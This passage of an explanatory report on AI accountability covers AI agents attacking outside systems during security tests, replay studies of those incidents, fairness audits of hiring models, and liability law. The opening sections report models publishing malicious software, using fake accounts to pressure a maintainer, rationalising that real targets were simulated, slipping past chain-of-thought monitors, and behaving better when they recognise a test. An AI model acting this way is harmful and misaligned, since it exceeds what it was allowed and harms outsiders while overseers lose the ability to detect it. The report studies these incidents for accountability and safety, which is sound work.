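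The evidence on the test's design is striking. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

After the incident, OpenAI also tested models with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get, and the rate at which they attacked systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. The attacks may have depended on both the test setup and the models' training, as with "capital" and "Dallas" in the earlier example. A model with different training might have behaved well in the same test setup, so the drop does not show that the setup caused 99% of the problem. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and it has an interest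 in showing that its customers were safe.

### Whether European law covers an internal test

OpenAI's report names its own safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board as the reviewing bodies. The report records when the company informed Hugging Face and the maker of the compromised software, but mentions no notice to a regulator.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, so the date a company became aware of one can matter. OpenAI says it learned on 20 July that its models might have attacked an outside company. A regulator could ask whether it should have known sooner, given the warnings in May, June and early July. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers after the incident but before OpenAI had finished investigating it.

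It is also debatable whether the AI Act applies. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and customers could not buy it in the configuration that OpenAI tested. The exemption is harder to justify once a test harms another company, because the victim needs an explanation just as much when the model was not for sale.

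### Anthropic's first explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into outsiders' systems in three incidents during security tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected. Anthropic suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was part of a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their chains of thought.

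In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have drawn firm conclusions about Claude's beliefs from the model's statements alone. By then, its researchers had replayed the incidents from different points and changed the evidence shown to the models.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In the replays, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual command results without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning during the task biased, because it interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue.

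A log can also give too favourable an impression of a model. In another incident, an internal research model stopped attacking after it identified its target as real. An investigator with only the log might have concluded that the model would stop in such cases, but in most of Anthropic's replays it continued the attack.

The explanation for Claude Opus 4.7 was different again. The model had identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted by the test. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. A clearer statement of what was permitted might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, whereas hints that the target was real would probably have been useless for Mythos 5.

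Anthropic could not find a single cause in training. The biased reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. A monitor that reads chains of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one group. The company found a fourth incident in that group in August, while collecting material for an outside investigation that METR had not yet started. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

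### Replaying the AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

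UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, in its words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The logs show that agents broke the rules even in some runs with the correct instructions, so the faulty prompt was not the whole explanation.

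The logs could not show whether Mythos 5 had thought the maintainer was a real person. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that mattered:

1. They took the summary of the work so far that the model would rely on to continue, at the point just before it submitted the malicious code.
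2. They edited facts in the summary, for example to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the responses of its tools so that nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be allowed and whether it would harm a real person.

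After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. Yet even with 16 edits, it attacked in every replay. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 30%).

Telling the model about its victim therefore made no visible difference, while an explicit prohibition prevented most of the attacks. This bears on the institute's responsibility as well as the model's behaviour, because the original test contained no such prohibition and the replays suggest that one would have greatly reduced the risk. The replays cannot show that a prohibition would have prevented the actual attack, and a model that sometimes ignores one is still dangerous.

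The model's mistaken arguments also tended to support the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than any other model in the study, but six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they stated, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

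A company that relied on chains of thought to detect such conduct would miss much of it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### Where the two investigations differ

Anthropic examined the same incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic and AISI shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than that of two separate investigations. AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review.

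According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and Järviniemi's team both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and Anthropic had already suggested in its September assessment that changes in training reduced biased reasoning. The other is that newer models are better at recognising a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly account for the good results of Claude Opus 5.5, which more often wrote that it might be under evaluation.

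Both explanations may be partly right. But if the improvement came mostly from recognising the test, it might not protect anyone outside the test. The problem was so pronounced with GPT-6 Astra that Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of the replays. Replays work best on models that cannot tell they are in a replay, and this may become a serious limit on the method.

These results differ from Anthropic's replays of its own incident, in which unambiguous evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 stop. In AISI's replays, 16 edits were not enough to stop the model. The tasks and edits were different, so neither result gives a general rule for what will stop it. An investigator who needs to know what would have prevented a particular incident has to replay that incident.

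### When the model's reasons matter

A court might need very little evidence about the agents' reasons to decide whether OpenAI had been careless. Logs and alerts show what the agents did, whose agents they were and which warnings reached staff. The main gap in the public record is why staff let the test continue in June. Emails and interviews could explain that without anyone having to interpret a model's activations.

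The model's reasons matter more for preventing the next incident. Better information was not enough, as it would have been if Mythos 5 had simply mistaken real people for simulated ones. The remedy therefore has to include explicit limits, isolation from the internet and monitoring that can stop an agent while it is working. After these findings, a company that gave Mythos 5 open internet access and no explicit limits would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack.

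## Establishing that a model treats people unfairly

Victims of a security failure can usually see that something went wrong, but a job applicant whom a model treats unfairly often can't, because she sees only her own rejection and not how the service scored anyone else. The bookkeeper may suspect that her surname or her sex counted against her, but a weak application could explain her score of 41 just as well. To find out, somebody has to compare the results of different people, or of different versions of the same application.

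### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

Unequal treatment means a person gets a worse result because of the group they belong to. For example, a model treats women unequally if it scores the same application lower when a woman's name replaces a man's. Unequal outcomes mean that one group does worse overall, whatever the reason. US employment law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which usually requires intent, and disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others and the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job.

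A model can produce unequal outcomes without unequal treatment. Suppose 40% of the women who apply for a job have a career gap, but only 10% of the men do. The screening service passes 12% of applications with a gap and 45% of those without, regardless of sex. The pass rates are then

women: 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 45% = 31.8%

men: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 45% = 41.7%.

Women pass about three quarters as often as men, but an investigator who only swapped the names on applications would find nothing wrong, because changing a name would not change the result.

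### How to run a paired test

A paired test detects unequal treatment by comparing how two versions of an application are treated when they differ only in a sign of group membership. Social scientists used this method on employers long before language models existed. In an American study from the early 2000s, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar résumés under names that suggested a white or a Black applicant.

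To test the screening service, an auditor could:

1. Collect several hundred applications that resemble those the service really receives.
2. Make two versions of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Using many names helps, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class.
3. Submit both versions with the service's own prompt and settings, in random order.
4. Turn each score into a decision, using the employer's cut-off.
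5. Count the pairs in which the two decisions differ.

Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 pairs and gets these invented results:

| | Woman's version selected | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version selected | 310 | 90 |
| Man's version rejected | 30 | 570 |

The service selects 400 of the men's versions (40%) and 340 of the women's (34%). The 880 pairs with matching decisions say nothing about which version the service prefers, so McNemar's test uses only the other 120. If names made no difference, these would split roughly 60 to 60, with a standard deviation of √120 / 2, or about 5.5. The actual split of 90 to 30 is about 5.5 standard deviations away from that. McNemar's statistic is the square of this distance:

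(90 − 30)² / (90 + 30) = 30.

If names had no effect, a statistic this high would occur by chance less than once in ten million tests. It is therefore strong evidence that the service treats the two versions differently, but it does not measure the size of the difference. The selection rates differ by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 8.

American regulators also compare selection rates as a ratio, and under the four-fifths rule of thumb they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85, so the service passes, although passing does not prove that a practice is lawful. This does not conflict with the result of McNemar's test, because a gap can be too small to attract attention under the rule and still be too large for chance to explain easily. If the service scored 100,000 women in the same way, about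 6,000 more of them would fail than if they had applied under men's names.

A very small difference can also fail the four-fifths rule. If an employer selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of 0.75 fails the rule, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. The rule was designed for real applicants, whose qualifications may differ, whereas the two versions in a paired test have the same qualifications. In the earlier example with career gaps, the ratio of 0.76 fails the rule, but a paired test on names would find no effect.

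### Measures that conflict

Some measures of fairness depend on who is qualified. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from one group can do the job, and 30 of 100 from another. A model selects 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in both groups, so its error rates are equal. It selects 45 people from the first group and 31 from the second, so the second group's selection rate is 0.69 times the first's. Of the people selected, 89% in the first group are qualified, compared with 77% in the second.

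The model is fair when judged by error rates but not by selection rates, and a high score means something different for each group. Except in special cases, no model can satisfy all three measures when the groups differ in the share of people who are qualified. As with attribution methods, an auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results. In hiring, error rates are also hard to obtain because employers rarely learn how well rejected applicants would have done.

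### Fair in a simple test, unfair in a realistic one

The wording of a fairness test can matter as much as the measure. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and instructed the models not to discriminate. With short, generic prompts, the models invited applicants from the different groups to interview at almost equal rates.

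The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed the Meta page's references to diversity, which had seemed a likely cause.

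When the three commercial models had to write their reasoning first, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A screening firm that tests its service with one client's instructions therefore cannot assume the result holds for the next client.

The bias was not evident in the written reasoning, which is consistent with the experiments on planted hints. In a closer study of Claude 4 Sonnet, Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the race or gender indicated. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's reasoning for any of them. If the indicated race or gender caused all 63 changes, the model discloses such influences less than about 5% of the time, by the 3/n bound.

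Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias by editing the models' activations. They averaged the activations for texts about each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction for race or gender. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation v with

v − (v·u − b)u,

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 along this direction and the other 1, the edit sets every reading to 2, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

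In the four edited open-weight models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the edit was not simply fitted to the résumés.

The edit also helped to identify a cause. In one experiment, the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or at a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, possibly for reasons other than race, such as a college's reputation. But the researchers had built the edit from explicit signs of race, and it shrank this gap too, so race is the more likely explanation. A firm that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to make such an edit.

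### Three studies with different results

Many employers remove names from applications. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether this is enough to prevent bias by language models. They generated 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and with men or women. Models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and gender from the activities and hobbies. On average, they ranked versions associated with Chinese men highest, and they tended to rank those associated with Indian and Malay applicants lowest.

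The groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. Tan and colleagues cite this against the objection that a model might reasonably see a robotics club as evidence of technical skill. In a smaller test with four models, the versions differed only in language, and the Chinese one still won most often. This does not settle whether the preference is unfair, because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese and a model could treat Mandarin as useful even when the advertisement does not ask for it. An employer could try to defend that preference only if it knew the preference existed.

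In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under 12 men's and 12 women's names, and the versions with women's names scored slightly higher on average. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, while for Llama 3.3 70B it could have been due to chance. An instruction to ignore names and gender made no significant difference.

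Replacing the name with a placeholder inevitably removed almost all of the gap, because it made the two versions of each résumé identical. Removing names would probably work less well in practice, because real résumés from men and women also differ in other ways, as the Singapore study shows. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés that contained it.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they would hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what salary they would offer. The models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but most offered them less money. The largest pay gap was 11 cents on the dollar, for the Mistral model in consulting jobs, but it was under 3 cents across all industries. The work began as a 2024 thesis and used models such as GPT-3.5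 and LLaMA 2, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

| Study | Models | Sign of group | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial models such as GPT-4o, and open-weight Gemma and Mistral models | Names, colleges | Up to 12 points in interview rate, favouring Black candidates and women |
| Tan and colleagues | 18 models from eight or more developers | Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | Average gap of 6 to 7 points between the best and worst groups, with Chinese and Caucasian men favoured |
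| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Japanese given names | Women 0.16 points higher on a 10-point scale |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three LLaMA 2 models | Names, pronouns | Women 14% likelier to be hired, but offered less pay by most models |

The sizes are not directly comparable. Because the scores were whole numbers, a gap as small as 0.16 points could mean that about one woman in six gained a full point. Whether that matters depends on how many applicants are close to the cut-off.

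The results probably point in different directions because each team changed something different. A given name carries little information about skill, whereas a hobby may suggest some, which may partly explain why women did better in the studies that used names and often worse in Singapore. The result also depends on what the model is asked, since the same model can favour women for the job and men for the salary. Hoffstedde and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected an older bias against women when they trained models on human preferences, but their experiment could not test this.

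An investigator therefore can't assume that a particular screening service favours women just because several studies found that language models do. All the models in the table are also older than the leading ones of late 2026. Favouring a group that employers have historically disadvantaged is still unequal treatment, and US discrimination law also protects men and white applicants.

Asking models for reasons is an unreliable remedy. In Singapore, it slightly increased the average gap between groups, though the effect varied by model. Gerszberg and colleagues found that it made models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone, without consistently reducing bias. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, also got mixed results when they asked five open-weight models to reason step by step about questions that invite gender stereotypes.

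### When the test decides the verdict

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that unfairness persists in generative models largely because researchers evaluate it badly. Small changes to a test can reverse its result, so nobody can tell whether a supposed improvement made a model fairer.

The researchers demonstrated this with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote four kinds of text about Christian and Muslim men and women. For each kind, they measured how often stereotyped words appeared and used the figure for the worst-affected group.

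| Kind of text | Highest rate of stereotyped words in any group | Result with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% | Fail |
| Continuation of a story | 23% | Fail |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% | Fail |
| Memo from a personnel department | 4% | Pass |

A developer could truthfully report only the memo result. The highest rate also varied from 9.4% to 12.5% when the test was repeated with different random draws, so a 10% limit would have made the verdict depend on the draw.

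Pearman and colleagues also found that results depended on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-32B correctly declined to guess on 99.9% of ambiguous questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic uses in its system card, but on only 78% of another set of questions about stereotypes.

As a remedy, Vladimirova and colleagues propose a Fairness Card, a short document that would accompany a model, a product or a research claim about fairness. It has eight mandatory fields:

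1. The model and system, including differences between the model and the product.
2. Intended users and uses.
3. The harms in question, and who defined them.
4. The groups tested, including combinations such as Muslim women.
5. The test procedure, including prompts, settings, number of samples and treatment of refusals.
6. The measures used, and the thresholds for passing.
7. Attempts to reduce unfairness, and their side effects.
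8. Plans for monitoring after release.

In the fifth field, the screening firm would have to disclose whether it tested its service with real clients' instructions and what happened to refusals. Hoffstedde and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o out of their results for résumés without names, because the applications it refused may have differed from the ones it scored. In a real service, somebody could lose an interview because of a refusal, so an auditor should count refusals as results.

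The argument explains why findings on fairness are hard to compare, but it goes too far if it implies that better evaluation is the main remedy. Even if the test had been perfectly documented, someone would still have had to change the model or the hiring process to close the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. Companies might also fill in cards as a formality. Vladimirova and colleagues accept that a company could choose flattering prompts, and that cards do not directly solve unfair decisions about jobs, credit or services, but they argue that a card at least shows which choices the company made, so that others can challenge those choices.

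### What mandatory audits reveal

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit figures. The auditor compares the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law covers many kinds of software, so a published audit may not be about a language model.

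These audits measure outcomes. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median and divides each share by the highest one. The summary of results would not show whether changing an applicant's name changes their score. It might also miss a gap at the employer's actual cut-off. For example, if the median is 50 and the cut-off is 60, men and women could score above 50 equally often while far fewer women reach 60. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require results by age or disability.

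Enforcement has been another weakness. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that the state comptroller found problems with enforcement in December 2025. An applicant who finds no published audit therefore can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool or has ignored the law.

### Mobley v. Workday

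Court-ordered disclosure can reveal more than a published summary, but it can be slow, as the best-known American case about automated hiring shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and been rejected every time, sometimes within hours.

Workday was not the employer, but Mobley argued that it was liable as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the court let the claims proceed, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* reports that the judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claim but accepted the disparate impact claim. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

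The federal government has meanwhile moved away from such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory. Mobley's private lawsuit continued.

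On 29 May 2026, the court held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. CDF Labor Law (2026) adds that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because under its contracts the data belongs to the customers. Workday did have to hand over the historical data behind its bias audits, according to PYMNTS. The plaintiffs can analyse that data themselves, but they can't see what Workday learned from its own tests. Other companies now have a reason to run such tests through their lawyers.

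In September 2026, the plaintiffs suing Workday asked the court to certify a class action over alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports their claim that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

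More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by the time of Workday's reply on 10 November. In that reply, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. It also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include age, and that their expert gave no opinion on causation. If Workday's account is accurate, the plaintiffs still cannot compare how often the tools favoured younger and older applicants, which is the basic comparison they need for the age claim.

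Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The company points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most applications are unsuccessful anyway. The plaintiffs say that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. A biased feature could lower an older applicant's chances considerably and still leave her with rejections from both groups of employers, so Workday would need to compare success rates between the two groups.

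Mobley's long run of rejections does not prove discrimination either. On the same figures, if every application had an independent 1 in 13 chance of success, 100 rejections in a row would occur about once in 3,000 cases. But one person's applications share the same strengths and weaknesses, so a candidate with an unusual career might be rejected repeatedly without any bias.

By early December 2026, the court had not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and it will hear arguments about the class action and the age claim on 9 March 2027. The case also provides no evidence about large language models in particular, because the descriptions of the three disputed features do not identify one. According to the court's May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a tool called Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from an application and a job advertisement and rates the match from "strong"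 to "low". According to Workday's filings, one of the other two features measures how well an application fits a job, and the other finds past applicants for recruiters.

### When statistics are enough

A tribunal can accept a well-designed paired test as proof of unequal treatment without knowing how the model works. Statistics on real applicants can also establish unequal outcomes, if the records show who was scored and what happened to them.

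An employer that wants to justify unequal outcomes could show that people with higher scores do better at work, which requires no knowledge of the model's computation. But someone may then propose a less harmful way to choose among applicants, and to respond, the employer has to know which features affect the scores. If most of the difference in outcomes between men and women comes from a penalty for career gaps, and career gaps do not predict poor bookkeeping, the employer could drop the penalty without losing anything useful.

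Repairing a model requires knowing enough about the cause to choose a remedy that works. Removing names helps if the model responds to names, but not if it infers the applicant's group from languages or hobbies. This knowledge need not be complete, since Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps without tracing every step from a name to a decision. After any repair, the auditor should rerun the original test on fresh applications and check whether the unfairness has moved to other groups or to refusals.

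Blaming discrimination for a particular rejection requires the most evidence. In the invented test, the service rejected 660 of the 1,000 women's versions, compared with 600 of the men's. The formula that Bürger and colleagues used for missing reasons implies that the woman's name influenced at least 60 of those 660 rejections, or 9%. If the service always gave the same answer to the same text, the figure would be 90 of 660, or about 14%. Either way, most of the rejected women would have failed under a man's name too, so the statistics prove that the service discriminates, but not that any particular woman lost an interview because of it.

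Whether the firm was at fault also depends on what it knew. Suppose it had run this test, noticed that the ratio of 0.85 passed the four-fifths rule, ignored the McNemar statistic of 30, and kept selling the service. Its own report would then show that it had strong evidence of unequal treatment. The bookkeeper's lawyer would want that report, but if the firm had arranged the test through its own lawyers, a court might let the firm withhold it.

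## Deciding who must answer when the cause stays unclear

Even with that report, the bookkeeper's lawyer might never find out why her application scored 41, but a tribunal would still have to decide whether somebody must answer for it. Some philosophers doubt that it can be fair to hold anyone responsible when nobody could have predicted what the model would do. But the law often assigns responsibility for harm even when its cause remains partly unknown.

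### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that it is sometimes unjust to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does. The argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal operation and the manufacturer for any departure from the manual.
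3. With a learning machine, nobody has enough control. Its behaviour depends on what it has learned, its maker cannot read this off from the inside, and some errors are an unavoidable part of learning.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

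The third premise only partly fits language models. The lift keeps learning while people use it, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so a company can test the version it is about to sell. Matthias's description of neural networks as black boxes that people can study only by trying out inputs fits better, although researchers can now see some of what happens inside.

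A bigger difficulty is that Matthias looks for control over individual outputs rather than over decisions about releasing and using the system. A developer cannot predict each reply, but it chooses whether to release the model and what to warn customers about. A deployer chooses which tasks to give the model, whether a person must confirm its actions, and how closely to monitor it. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts in his example without a proper warning. In another footnote, he dismisses statistics about how reliably lifts work because they do not rule out a particular error.

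That dismissal is hard to accept. A company whose service fails about ten times a day can be fairly sure that it will harm some customers tomorrow, even if it can't say which ones. Knowing the kind of harm and its approximate rate is enough to make precautions reasonable.

The argument still applies when everyone involved took proper care and no sensible test would have revealed the harm. Blaming somebody would then be unjust, but the victim need not bear the loss. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the law can make a company pay without blaming it.

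### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned of a different injustice, in which people blame the human operator closest to the accident, who had little control over the system. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

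Suppose a recruiter at the bookkeeper's prospective employer has to confirm every rejection. The employer can then say that a person made the decision, even though a recruiter who confirms 300 rejections in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. An investigator should find out what the recruiter could see, how often recruiters overruled the score, and what happened to those who did. If the recruiter saw only a score of 41, and recruiters almost never overruled scores, the employer and the screening firm had far more control over the outcome than the recruiter did.

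### Negligence and an airline's chatbot

A negligence claimant usually has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused damage. A court judging the screening firm would want to know which tests the firm ran, what the results were and how it responded. The court could learn all this without understanding the model's computation.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how little a tribunal may need to know about the system. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the lower fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid full price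 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". In its view, the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

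Nobody explained why Air Canada's chatbot had given the wrong answer. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI.

The airline relied on contract terms without producing them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal therefore drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 for each flight.

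The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is a weak precedent. In a message to a mailing list of lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and rather superficially analysed. The tribunal inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify itself. A better-prepared company could have produced test results, and the tribunal would then have had to decide how many wrong answers a careful airline may tolerate. The chatbot's error was also easy to spot because the right answer was on the same website, whereas no web page gives the correct score for the bookkeeper's application.

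### Liability without fault in the European Union

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

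A product is defective if it is less safe than people may reasonably expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after release. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, which could be very difficult with a language model.

The directive reduces this difficulty by giving claimants access to evidence. If a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, and in that case a developer could not simply hand over a file of weights.

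The court must also presume a defect or a causal link in certain cases, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
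| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The last row matters most for language models, because a company that argues nobody can explain its model may be helping the claimant. The presumption will help claimants more in some countries than in others. In Germany, a civil court must normally be convinced that a fact is true, so "likely" is a much lower standard. The presumption may change little in Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing that something is more likely than not.

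A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer would have a weak case for this defence if it argued only that neural networks are poorly understood, because discovering a defect is easier than explaining it. Testers could find in a few thousand trials that an assistant sometimes deletes the wrong files, even if nobody knew why. The defence would be more plausible for a hidden trigger that no feasible test could have found. Member states may exclude this defence, subject to conditions.

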